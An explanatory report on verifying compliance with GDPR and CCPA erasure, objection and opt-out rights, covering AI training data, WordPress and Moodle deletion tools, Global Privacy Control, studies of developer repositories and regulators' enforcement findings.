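# Privacy compliance under GDPR and CCPA as a model for verifying limits on AI training data

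## Data rights, AI training and what there is to verify

Data protection law gives people some control over what organisations do with information about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) on 1 January 2020. A later Californian statute added to the CCPA from 2023. Under both laws, people can ask a company to send them a copy of their data or to delete the data, and companies have built forms, databases and routines to handle these requests. Developers of AI language models receive them too, because they train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it by or about identifiable people.

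A developer can easily say that it has complied with a request, but checking this is harder. The person who made the request starts with no access to the developer's storage, its training data or the inside of the model, and an outside auditor often has little more. Somebody has to decide which records or tests would be enough to show compliance. The same problem arises with every *data-use restriction*, meaning any limit on using data for training: an erasure request, an objection, a withdrawn consent, a licence term or an *opt-out signal*. An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement, such as a line in a website's robots.txt file, that rules out a certain use of the data.

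### Personal data, controllers and rights

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. A name qualifies, and so does a forum post under a pseudonym if somebody could reasonably trace it to its writer. "Processing" means doing almost anything with such data, from collecting it to erasing it.

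Most duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An AI developer that hires another firm to collect web pages on its instructions will generally be the controller, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. If the developer instead acquires a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, each is responsible for its own processing, so a person whose posts are in both copies may have to write to both.

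The GDPR rights that matter most for training include access and objection. Article 15 lets people find out whether a controller is processing data about them and obtain a copy. Article 21 lets them object, for reasons related to their own situation, to processing that rests on the controller's "legitimate interest" or on a public task. The controller must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. An objection to processing for direct marketing always succeeds.

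Article 17, the right to erasure, is more conditional than its popular name, the "right to be forgotten", suggests. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) sets out six grounds, and a request needs at least one of them:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains;
- the person has objected successfully, or objects to direct marketing;
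- the processing was unlawful;
- a law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data from a minor, on the basis of consent, through an online service.

Even then, a controller may refuse in five situations: where it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. An auditor who finds the data still in place therefore has to establish whether a ground for erasure applied, and whether an exception did, before concluding that there was a violation.

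The CCPA has counterparts to all three rights. *Analyzing developer discussions on EU and US privacy legislation compliance* (Kapitsaki, Papoutsoglou and colleagues, 2025) matches them roughly as follows.

| What the person wants | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| To see the data | Access (Article 15) | Rights to know and to access |
| To have it deleted | Erasure (Article 17) | Right to delete |
| To stop a use of it | Objection (Article 21) | Opt-out of sale or sharing |

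The largest gap is in the last row. Kapitsaki and colleagues point out that California's opt-out covers only the selling and sharing of personal information. The statute defines "sharing" narrowly, as passing data on for advertising across different sites. A social network that trains its own model on its users' posts does neither, so the opt-out does not obviously apply, while a European user can object. If the network licenses the posts to an AI developer for money, that looks like a sale, which a Californian user could opt out of. California's deletion right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the statute excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A Californian whose public blog is scraped into a training dataset therefore has much less to invoke than a European.

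### The duty to show compliance

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the general principles of data protection, such as collecting no more data than necessary and keeping it no longer than necessary. Article 5(2) adds *accountability*, which requires the controller to comply with these principles and be able to show that it does. A developer that honoured an objection but kept no record of doing so therefore still has a legal problem. The CCPA has no formal list of principles, though Kapitsaki and colleagues count accountability among its central ideas.

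The GDPR does not prescribe one form of proof. A service usually stores data about its own users (*application data*) under an account identifier, so the controller can at least look up an account and see what it contains. Text from the open web has no such identifier. The EDPB still holds developers who scrape data to the accountability principle, though it concedes that they may be unable to determine exactly whose data a scraped dataset contains and that it is "not obvious" how to meet the principle in that case.

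### How a language model is made

A developer first collects text with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Other programs then remove spam, broken markup, low-quality pages and extra copies of the same text, such as a news story that hundreds of sites reprinted. What remains is the *training corpus*. In each step of training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the software adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, selected set of examples to fit the model for conversation or some other task. Each document slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight reflects a great many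 documents, so the finished weights contain no separate record of a document or author that someone could look up or delete. Models can still memorise passages and reproduce them, and lawyers dispute whether a trained model itself holds personal data.

### Legitimate interest as the basis for training

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) before it processes personal data. Private developers who scrape the web usually rely on legitimate interest (Article 6(1)(f)). The EDPB observes that consent is hardly practical because a scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and cannot identify most of them.

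The EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidance on this legal basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026, two years after the consultation draft. The guidelines set three conditions, all of which must be met. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than speculative; building a conversational assistant can qualify. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would work equally well. For training, a developer may therefore have to narrow its collection criteria rather than scrape a large part of the internet. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest, which depends on how the processing affects them and what they could reasonably expect.

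The controller should carry out and document this assessment before processing begins, so an auditor can ask for a dated record. That record will contain the developer's reasoning about a whole category of processing, but will not show whether any particular person's data went into the corpus.

The choice of legal basis also determines which requests people can make. Because training rests on legitimate interest, the Article 21 right to object applies, and a successful objection is a ground for erasure. In a statement on LinkedIn's AI training, the DPC said users can object through a switch in their account settings or a separate objection form. Meta, which trains on public but not private Facebook and Instagram posts, also offers objection forms, and the DPC monitors how they work.

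### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. As of early December 2026 it is still a proposal.

In April 2026 the member states opposed the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated this as final. Six months later they reversed their position. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. That position includes the article, renumbered 88bis. Negotiations on a final text have to wait for the European Parliament, where Rijo (2026) reports more than 1,000 amendments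 in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027.

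Commentators disagree about what the Council's article would do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as codifying current practice. On that reading, developers would not need consent, the balancing test would stay because it belongs to Article 6(1)(f), and the right to object would apply to all AI processing whatever its legal basis. The privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI*, a statement of 23 October 2026, that the text presumes the company's interest is overriding and that its references to existing safeguards add nothing because those safeguards already apply. At least one fact in the statement is doubtful, since it counts Germany among the supporters, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against, with Austria and Estonia. But noyb has a point about the safeguards for ordinary training, because Article 21 already covers processing based on legitimate interest. Extending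 the right to object would matter only where a developer relied on another basis, such as a contract with its users. On either reading, people could still object, and someone would still have to check how the developer responded.

Two other parts of the Council's text would change what there is to check. A company that finds health data or other specially protected data in its training data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A verifier would need different evidence for deletion than for blocking. Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. A developer that bought such data for training could then answer an erasure request by arguing that the GDPR does not apply to its copy.

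### Four claims about one request

Suppose Marta, a translator in Lisbon, has an account with a professional network whose owner also trains language models. Years ago she posted there about a quarrel with a former client. On 3 March she turns off the AI-training switch in her settings and asks the company to erase the post. The company finished training Model A in January on a corpus that included the post, and it will start training Model B in June. On 20 March it writes to her that it has dealt with her request.

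That sentence could stand for any of four claims:

1. The company recorded the request.
2. The data is gone from storage.
3. The company kept the data out of training.
4. The data no longer affects the model.

Each needs different evidence. A single dated entry is enough to show that the request was recorded, but not that anyone acted on it. The entry must link Marta's account to both her erasure request and her objection to training on everything else she wrote.

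The company can claim that the post is gone from storage only after accounting for every place that might have held it, including the main database and its replicas, the search index, backups, exports on an analyst's disk, and the stored copy of the January corpus. A *deletion log* records that a deletion was requested and carried out, without keeping the deleted data. It is evidence of deletion from the places the deletion routine covered, but not of the deletion of copies that nobody had listed.

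The claim that the company kept the post out of training is false for Model A, and nothing the company does after January can make it true. For Model B, the evidence would be a record of what the June corpus contained, together with some reason to believe that the company trained Model B only on that corpus. Erasing the post from the network's database does not prove the claim, because an engineer may build the June corpus from an export made in February, or a crawler may pick up the copy that the former client pasted into a public blog. Conversely, if Marta had only objected to training, the post would properly have stayed online while the company left it out of the corpus.

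The claim that the data no longer affects the model is the hardest to support, because testing it directly requires comparing Model A with a model trained without the post, which doesn't exist unless the company trains one. The company could retrain Model A without the post. It could also try *machine unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set, and then offer test results as evidence. A filter that stops Model A from printing the post would not remove the post's influence on the weights. If the company kept every copy of the post out of the June corpus, the post could affect Model B only indirectly, through traces in any Model A output used for training.

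On 20 March, the company can truthfully tell Marta that it recorded her request and, if its deletion routines have finished, that her post is gone from storage. It can only make a promise about Model B, because that model's training does not begin until June. It has had seventeen days to address Model A.

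## How open-source projects build erasure, opt-out and access into code

To show that it recorded Marta's request and deleted her post from storage, the company needs software that does both and keeps a record of having done so. Programmers have written a lot of this software since the GDPR took effect. Much of it is *open source*, meaning anyone may read the code, so an outsider can see how a deletion request gets from the form to the database. WordPress, a program for running websites, and Moodle, a learning platform for schools and universities, both publish detailed instructions for developers. Both also depend on plugins, which are add-ons written by other people, so the core developers cannot know in advance where a particular site stores personal data. Each project has had to account for that in its design.

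### From the request to the backups

The software first records the request, with its date, the person's contact details and what they asked for. The date matters because the GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond and the CCPA gives a business 45 days. The software then checks the person's identity. If it accepts an impostor, that person can obtain someone else's data or have their account erased. A common method is to email a link to the address on file, although this confirms only that whoever clicks the link can open that inbox. California does not let businesses demand proof of identity for an opt-out of sale, where a mistake does little harm.

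The software then has to find the person's records. Most applications store data in tables, and a row in one table refers to a row in another by number. If Marta is user 512, each of her comments has 512 in the column for the author. A *data map* lists the tables and columns where such numbers, email addresses or other identifiers occur. It can also cover uploaded files, search indexes and outside services that receive copies. The software will not find records in places the map omits.

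Each component of the application needs its own routine to export or delete the data the search has found. Deleting can mean removing a whole row or, if other records depend on it, overwriting the parts that identify the person. A routine has to leave a record alone if a law requires the company to keep it. The deletion log records the outcome for each component, including the reason for keeping any data. It should contain enough information, such as a request number that the person also receives, to answer later questions about the request.

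A company that imports a partner's mailing list every month will add back people who asked to be removed unless it keeps a record of their requests. This record is called a *suppression list*, and it usually stores hashes of the addresses. A hash is a short value that a program computes from the address. The same address always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the address back from it. Someone could still hash a long list of likely addresses and look for matches, so careful systems mix a secret key into the calculation. The software also has to convert every address to one standard form before hashing it, because "Marta@example.com" and "marta@example.com" give unrelated hashes. California's deletion platform for data brokers works with hashed identifiers too. A suppression list works only if every import routine checks it.

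Backups are harder, and European regulators have repeatedly found them to be a weak point. They are often compressed files that nobody is supposed to alter, so removing one person's rows from each of them is seldom practical. The usual solution is to let every backup expire after a fixed period, say 30 days, and to repeat all recent deletions if anyone restores an old copy. This works only if the company stores the deletion log outside the database. Otherwise, restoring a backup made before Marta's request brings back her data and erases the record of her request.

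### WordPress

WordPress added export and erasure tools in version 4.9.6, in May 2018. WordPress' *Adding the Personal Data Eraser to Your Plugin* explains the erasure procedure. A site administrator enters the requester's username or email address, and WordPress emails the requester a link to confirm the request. Once the requester confirms, the administrator starts the erasure. The administrator can also force an erasure if necessary. WordPress uses the email address as the key to all records because many people in its database, such as those who comment without signing in, have no account.

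Each plugin that stores personal data is supposed to register an *eraser*, a function that receives an email address and deletes what the plugin has stored about it. Exporters work in much the same way. WordPress calls the registered erasers one after another. A large deletion could exceed the server's time limit, so an eraser handles only a limited batch, such as 200 comments, and WordPress calls it again with the next page number until it has finished. After each batch the eraser returns four pieces of information:

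- whether it removed anything;
- whether it retained anything;
- messages for the administrator that explain why it retained something;
- whether it has finished.

When the erasure finishes, WordPress shows the administrator whether it erased all the personal data it found. WordPress' *Privacy Related Options, Hooks and Capabilities* lists two events to which the site's owner can attach code, the confirmation of a request and the completion of the last eraser. Both are convenient places to write a permanent deletion log.

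The reports that WordPress erasers return are weak evidence that data was deleted. An early patch in the design ticket returned the number of items removed and retained, but the documented version returns only yes or no. The documentation's sample eraser, which strips location data from comments, sets "removed" to yes after calling the deletion function, without checking whether the deletion succeeded.

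Working in batches can also leave data behind. Suppose a developer adapts the sample, which handles 500 comments at a time, to delete the comments themselves. If a user has written 1,200 comments, the eraser deletes the first 500 and leaves 700. It then requests page 2, which starts at the 501st remaining comment and so contains only the last 200. The eraser deletes those and, because the page was not full, reports that it has finished. The administrator's screen shows a successful erasure while 500 comments are still in the database. The original sample avoids this problem because it removes only the coordinates attached to the comments and leaves the comments in place.

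By design, WordPress's erasure tool leaves some data in place, including the person's account, which the administrator has to delete separately. If a plugin has not registered an eraser, WordPress has no code to call for deleting that plugin's data, and the final message does not indicate that the data remains. Similarly, the WordPress tool for drafting privacy policies gathers text only from WordPress itself and from participating plugins.

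### Moodle

Moodle closes part of this gap by requiring a declaration from every plugin, including those that store no personal data. The rules are in Moodle's *Privacy API*, a guide for plugin developers whose contents the project has since moved to a newer site. (An API is a set of functions through which one program uses another.)

A Moodle plugin without personal data must include a "null provider", a short piece of code that states why the plugin holds none. For the monthly calendar block, the reason is that it only shows existing calendar data. A plugin qualifies only if it sends nothing to outside services, has no tables with user data, including IP addresses, and saves no user preferences. The comments block does not qualify because, although it stores nothing itself, it causes another part of Moodle to store comments, and no other component can determine which user they relate to.

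A Moodle plugin that stores personal data has to describe each table and field that contains it, along with any data it sends elsewhere. The plugin that connects Moodle to external teaching tools declares that it transmits the user's ID and full name. It does not have to name the recipient, because each site configures its own. An auditor would learn from the declaration that copies exist outside Moodle, but would have to ask the site's administrators where they went.

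The plugin must also supply functions that find a user's data, export it and delete it. The export and deletion functions work only on the places the search has found. In Moodle's example, the forum plugin, a simple query finds the forums where the user has started a discussion. The full query also covers posts, ratings, subscriptions to forums and to single discussions, digest and tracking settings, and records of which posts the user has read. With the simple query, a student who had only replied to others would appear to have no forum data, so an export would omit her replies and a deletion would leave them in place.

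Moodle treats a teacher's comment on a student's work as the student's personal data, even though the teacher wrote it, so searching an author column for the student's number would miss it. The main assignment plugin may have no record of such comments, because smaller plugins attached to it store them.

Moodle still relies on people to approve deletions. According to Moodle's *Data privacy*, a user selects "Delete all of my personal data" on a request page, and the site's privacy officer receives a notification and approves the request. Moodle also lists courses and activities whose retention period has ended, and a scheduled task deletes their user data after an administrator confirms the list.

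Moodle checks the declarations with automated tests, which are small programs that run code and compare the result with the expected one. One test looks for the privacy code in every additional plugin, so an organisation that runs Moodle's tests before installing new software cannot use a plugin that lacks this code. Moodle also gives administrators a registry that shows which plugins comply. These checks establish that a plugin has made a declaration, but a plugin with an empty deletion function would still pass a test that only looks for the privacy code.

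Other tests check what the functions do. Moodle can import course enrolments from a text file, and the test for that plugin creates five pending enrolments, searches for the first user's data, and checks that the search returns exactly two courses. A test like this would expose an incomplete search, but someone has to write one for each plugin. Moodle's *Privacy API/Utilities* provides a script for checking compliance but warns that the script does not replace proper tests.

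### One request through five tables

Suppose Marta once bought a course from a small website and now wants it to erase her data. The site's database has five tables. `users` contains her name, email address, password and ID number, 512. `comments` and `logins` refer to her by that number. `newsletter` contains only email addresses. `payments` contains her number, the amount she paid, and the name and postal address on the invoice. Assume that tax law requires the site to keep invoices until the end of the tenth year after the sale.

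Marta submits her request on the morning of 4 May 2026 and clicks the confirmation link a few minutes later. The software looks up her email address and finds that she is user 512. It then searches the other tables, three by user number and `newsletter` by email address, and finds 54 rows in all.

The software deletes from `users` last. If it started there, the database might reject the deletion because other rows still refer to user 512. Worse, a developer might have set the database to delete all dependent rows automatically, which would delete the invoice too.

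It deletes 11 of Marta's 14 comments. Other people have replied to the remaining three, so it replaces their text with "deleted comment" and removes her number, which keeps the replies in place. It deletes her login records and her newsletter subscription, and adds a keyed hash of her address to the suppression list. In `payments` it removes the number 512 but keeps the invoice. Finally it deletes her row in `users` and repeats the search for her number and email address, which now finds nothing. The log for request 118 looks like this:

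| Table | Found | Deleted | Overwritten | Kept | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `comments` | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 | Replies by other users |
| `logins` | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 | |
| `newsletter` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hash added to suppression list |
| `payments` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Tax law, until 31 December 2034; user number removed |
| `users` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Second search | 0 | | | | Last backup with this data expires 3 June 2026 |

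The site should tell Marta that it is keeping one invoice and why, and that her old data will remain in backups until 3 June. Until then, the log also has to contain the number 512 so that the software can repeat the deletion if anyone restores a backup. After that date, the site can remove the number.

The second search uses the same data map as the first, so it misses the same data. Neither would find another customer's comment that begins "As Marta explained", or a spreadsheet of customers that an employee downloaded in April. For 30 days, an auditor could restore to a separate machine the backup from the night before the request and search it independently. After that backup expires, the auditor has only the log and the code that wrote it.

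An access request is another check, because it uses the same map. If Marta had asked for a copy of her data on 3 May, the export should have included the same 54 records. Anything she noticed was missing would probably have survived the deletion too.

### Reading the Global Privacy Control signal

Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets people in California opt out of the sale of their data without filling in a form on every website. It is a setting in some browsers and an extension for others, and it automatically adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to each page request the browser sends. Code on the page can read the same preference from the variable `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`. California requires businesses that sell or share personal information to treat the signal as a valid opt-out.

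On the server, a few lines are enough to read it:

```
gpc = request.headers.get("Sec-GPC") == "1"

if gpc and user:
    record_opt_out(user.id, source="GPC")

allow_sale = not (gpc or has_opted_out(user))
```

The first line checks whether the signal is present. If the visitor has signed in, the next two store the opt-out under their account, so that it also applies on their phone and to any later sale from the company's database. The last line permits a sale only if there is neither a signal nor a stored opt-out. A browser without GPC sends no signal, and the code must not treat its absence as consent or use it to cancel an earlier choice.

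The rest of the application then has to act on `allow_sale` before it adds an advertiser's tracking script to the page or passes data to a partner. Developers can easily miss a case. For example, many sites save finished pages to answer visitors faster, and a visitor with GPC might receive a saved copy that already contains the tracker.

Outsiders can test part of this without the company's cooperation by loading the same page with the signal on and off and comparing which other companies their browser contacts. They cannot see transfers between the company's servers and its partners, so to check those an auditor would need records of what the company sent and when. A site can publish a small file, `gpc.json`, to announce that it honours the signal, but this is only a statement of intent. Like California's opt-out, the signal does not cover a company's own AI training.

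### What developers discuss and change

WordPress and Moodle are large projects with unusually full documentation. For a wider view, researchers have turned to GitHub, where millions of projects store their code. Kapitsaki and colleagues collected 32,820 closed *issues* that mention the GDPR, the CCPA or a related law from 13,227 projects. Issues are discussion threads in which people report faults or request features. In *Evolution of repositories and privacy laws*, Kapitsaki and Papoutsoglou (2025) similarly collected 37,213 *commits* (recorded changes to a project's code), or 36,807 without duplicates.

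| Topic | Issues, keyword search | Issues, read by hand | Commits, keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1,137 (3.46%) | 102 (9.19%) | 555 (1.51%) |
| Opt-out | 604 (1.84%) | 27 (2.43%) | 153 (0.42%) |
| Access | 522 (1.59%) | 40 (3.60%) | 84 (0.23%) |
| Objection | 29 (0.09%) | 0 | 4 (0.01%) |
| Accountability | 75 (0.23%) | 1 (0.09%) | Not counted |

Erasure ranks first in every column, though developers wrote far more often about consent (13.48% of the issues) and cookies (12.85%). The right to object, which Europeans mainly rely on when a company trains AI on their data, hardly appears. Some developers may have described an objection as an opt-out, but there is little sign of a body of open-source code that an AI developer could copy to handle objections.

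The low figure for accountability is weaker evidence than it looks. A programmer who adds a deletion log is unlikely to write "accountability" in the description, and Kapitsaki and colleagues found enough work on logging to give it its own category. Their hand-read sample also shows how much a keyword search can miss. The search found four mentions of storage limitation, the rule against keeping data too long, among all 32,820 issues, while human readers found 12 in a sample of 1,110. The percentages in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because the sample contained only issues that name a law in the title or opening text, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

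Most projects seem to have dealt with privacy law only once. In Kapitsaki and Papoutsoglou's data, 59% of projects had a single relevant commit. It would be worrying if developers never updated their deletion routines as they added new tables, but they may have done so in commits that did not name the law, which the search would have missed.

Kapitsaki and Papoutsoglou also read 594 commits from the 70 most popular projects. Sixty-seven of the commits implemented a user right. One of these, in the community software Forem, added a searchable table of deletion requests, which is the kind of record an auditor would ask for. Another 268 commits changed privacy policies or documentation, although 235 came from a single collection of Microsoft manuals.

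Code changes made for the GDPR appear to take somewhat more work than others. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) compared 31,462 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other developers review before accepting them. Half mentioned the GDPR, and the other half came from the same projects but didn't mention it. The median GDPR request added 57 lines of code, against 19 for the others, and changed four files instead of two. The differences were statistically significant, as even slight ones will be in a sample this large, but the effect sizes were small, between 0.03 and 0.14, so the two groups overlap heavily. The median GDPR request also stayed open for 418 days, against under two for the others, which is hard to reconcile with the effect size of 0.14 for the same measure.

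Franke and colleagues also surveyed 56 developers, most of them recruited through Twitter and Reddit. Four named erasure as the hardest requirement to implement. One of them explained that a project may want to keep using results derived from a person's data after deleting the data, which requires anonymising those results properly.

When Franke and colleagues asked developers how they judged their own compliance, 15 said they had consulted lawyers. Some found this helpful because it prevented misunderstandings, but more complained that it slowed the work, and one called it "mostly a box ticking exercise". Others relied on company training, their own judgement, or online articles, which one respondent described as often incomplete or wrong. One saw "really no good way" to evaluate compliance. None of the quoted answers mentions deleting a test user and then searching for remaining data.

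Even a closed issue does not show that anyone built the feature. In *The whos, whats, and whys of issues related to personal data*, Hennig, Schulte and colleagues (2025) read 652 issues about data protection and followed each to its outcome. Developers had implemented a feature in 128 cases, fixed a fault in 42 and referred the issue elsewhere in 79. In 83 cases the researchers could not tell what had happened, for example because somebody had closed the issue without recording a solution. The total of 32,820 closed issues therefore includes an unknown number that led to no change in the code.

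In 19 of the 652 issues, people asked what data was stored about them. They made these access requests on a public page for reporting software faults, so the requests would not appear in a company's request log unless someone copied them there.

Hennig and colleagues also had trouble with keywords. About 63% of their initial search results had nothing to do with data protection, because programmers use terms such as "fingerprinting" and "cookie notice" in other senses. Searching for the names of laws returns fewer irrelevant results. Only 6% of the sample that Kapitsaki and colleagues read by hand was irrelevant. But this method misses any project that built a deletion routine without mentioning a law.

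### Checking whether the deletion works

None of these four studies ran any project's deletion code, so the faulty eraser that leaves 500 comments behind would count the same in their figures as one that works.

Shezan, Su and colleagues (2023) built *CHKPLUG*, a program that analyses the code of WordPress plugins to find some kinds of GDPR violation. It represents each plugin as a graph that connects parts written in different programming languages, such as a form on a web page and the script that processes it, and searches the graph for patterns that indicate a violation. Its results matched manual reviews of the same plugins in 89.3% of positive cases and 98.8% of negative ones. Analysing code this way is closer to a test of compliance than counting keywords, but it examines only the plugin's code, so it cannot show what remains in a particular site's database after a particular request.

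Someone has to run the software to see what it does with personal data. Kapitsaki and Papoutsoglou cite a study in which researchers recorded the network traffic of 109 mobile apps and compared it with what the companies disclosed in response to users' access requests. At least 39% of the apps had sent device identifiers to third parties without disclosing it, and at least 26% had done the same with location data.

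Erasure can be tested in the same way. The tester creates a fictional user, makes sure every table contains something about them, submits an erasure request and then searches the whole database for any remaining data. *Problem in GDPR regulations provided by core wordpress*, a bug report by the user fs5ve on behalf of researchers at the University of Virginia and Johns Hopkins University, describes a similar experiment. The researchers installed WordPress 5.9 with a plugin for user profiles, created an ordinary account and asked WordPress to delete its data. They reported the outcome as a defect, and the project closed the report as invalid. WordPress leaves accounts in place and calls only the erasers that plugins have registered, so personal data can remain in the database even when an erasure runs exactly as documented.

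## What regulators find when they check deletion and opt-out

Regulators can demand answers and internal documents that researchers reading GitHub cannot see. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) examined how controllers handle erasure requests, and the EDPB published the combined findings in February 2026. California has built a public system that lets a person reach more than 650 companies with one deletion request, and its officials have penalised companies that obstruct opt-outs. AI developers considering similar procedures can learn from how well these have worked so far.

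### Erasure in Europe

The European authorities wrote a questionnaire together, but each decided whom to send it to. Denmark's authority chose online casinos, Estonia's and Greece's chose retailers with loyalty programmes, and five authorities each wrote to hundreds or thousands of organisations. Nine authorities were conducting formal investigations, while the other 23 were only gathering facts. A few of those 23 accepted anonymous answers.

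The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, a response rate of just under 10%. The rate is low mainly because four authorities wrote to a great many controllers and heard back from between 0.6% and 14% of them. The other authorities that were gathering facts had response rates of at least 60%, and every controller contacted in a formal investigation answered. Spain's authority received twice as many answers as it sent invitations, because some recipients forwarded theirs to other hospitals and health departments.

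The EDPB suggests several reasons why controllers elsewhere did not respond, including summer holidays, outdated addresses, having no procedure for erasure requests and fear of an investigation. Controllers that did not respond because they had no procedure would probably have scored worse than those that did, so the results may be too favourable.

More than half of the responses (431) came from public bodies, about half of them local authorities. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year, so many of the procedures they described had rarely been used. A social network that trains models on its users' posts is more like the larger companies in the survey, which received more requests and tended to have more formal procedures.

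Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it "high". These are overall impressions, and nobody calculated what share of requests controllers had honoured. The authorities that ran formal investigations found that controllers usually acted on requests and that most refusals rested on a valid exception. The same problems nevertheless came up in many countries:

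| Problem | Authorities that raised it |
|---|---|
| No documented or complete procedure | 17 |
| Deletion from backups | Half |
| Too little information for the people concerned | 13 |
| Exceptions misapplied or not assessed case by case | More than a dozen |
| Weak anonymisation in place of deletion | Several |
| Account closure confused with erasure | A few |

Without a written procedure, the outcome of a request depends on which employee receives it. Some controllers could not say how many requests they had refused. Others searched for a person's data without consulting their record of processing activities, the inventory of data uses that the GDPR requires. One believed that erasure did not by default cover personal data in emails, so its staff could have told someone in good faith that they had erased everything while that person's data remained in their inboxes.

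Many controllers also left backups out of the search without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that a controller may leave backups intact if it repeats the deletions on any system it restores from them. Many had no procedure for this and waited for newer backups to overwrite older ones. Others deleted data in stages over long periods, and one authority found it hard to decide whether this counted as erasure "without undue delay", as the GDPR requires. Auditors have no official time limit for deleting data from backups, though the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "undue delay" means for them.

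One controller had a tool that collected all of a person's data at the end of its retention period, moved it to a separate system that employees could not open, and erased it a month later. The EDPB lists this among good practices. But the data still exists during that month, so a log entry that reads "deleted" on the day of the move would be wrong.

Anonymisation can legitimately replace deletion, because the GDPR does not apply to data that nobody can trace to a person. Several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of a record or replaced the name with a code, and large organisations did not reliably do better than mid-sized ones. If a clinic changes "Marta Silva" to "patient 7741" but keeps her date of birth and postcode, someone with another list that contains her name and both details can probably identify her. The same mistake is easy to make with training text. Removing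 Marta's name from her post about the quarrel would not anonymise it if the details of the job still pointed to her.

Some controllers let people delete an account, profile or app and considered this erasure, but kept the data behind it in their internal systems. The WordPress eraser can do the opposite, removing data from the plugins but leaving the account. In both cases, the person sees a plausible confirmation that covers only part of the data.

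The EDPB mentions, as a good practice, software that automatically generates a record as proof of deletion when a controller grants a request. Such a record is better evidence than a note an employee writes from memory when an auditor asks. It can still be wrong if the software reports success without checking the result, as the sample eraser in the WordPress documentation does. The EDPB separately recommends that controllers verify that the data was erased. Some controllers also send their own staff fake requests to see whether they follow the procedure. These exercises could also test the deletion itself if someone searched the databases afterwards.

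The questionnaire could not replace a test of that kind, because it collected controllers' own accounts of what they do. Some authorities also read internal documents, but a deletion routine can be well documented and still fail to delete data.

Complaints give regulators a closer look at individual cases. Erasure is the most frequent topic in the EDPB's register of final decisions in cross-border cases, with more than 500 decisions. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them. Malta's authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quote but never bought a policy.

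Complaint figures are a poor measure of how often companies confirm an erasure but overlook a copy of the data. People can tell when a company ignores or refuses their request, but they usually have no reason to complain once it tells them their data has been erased.

### Why opt-outs are easier to check

An opt-out from sale or sharing should have effects that an outsider can often observe. For example, an investigator can compare the trackers on a page with the Global Privacy Control signal on and off, and software can repeat the test on thousands of sites.

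California's attorney general used this approach against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million. The state alleged that Sephora's website kept sending visitors' data to advertising and analytics companies even when visitors had turned on the signal. A retailer in that position can hardly rely on its own log of opt-outs, since the investigator has a recording of what the site did.

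Regulators can also inspect opt-out forms. In August 2026 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, issued a decision against LocateSmarter, a data broker in Iowa. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. According to *ICYMI* (2026), from Governor Newsom's office, LocateSmarter had registered late and refused opt-outs from Californians who did not enter part of their Social Security number. Anyone who opened the form could see this requirement. The company must pay a fine and change its practices.

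Outsiders have far less to observe when a company deletes data. A tester can open an account with an email address used nowhere else, ask for erasure and wait. If advertising arrives at that address months later, the company probably kept the address or had already passed it on. If nothing arrives, the tester has learned very little, because a company can keep an address for years without writing to it.

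It is also hard for outsiders to see whether a company trains on its own users' data, even when users can opt out. If Marta turns off the AI-training switch, her browser contacts the same servers as before. The switch may control an internal export that only the company can see, so checking it requires the same kind of inside access as checking a deletion.

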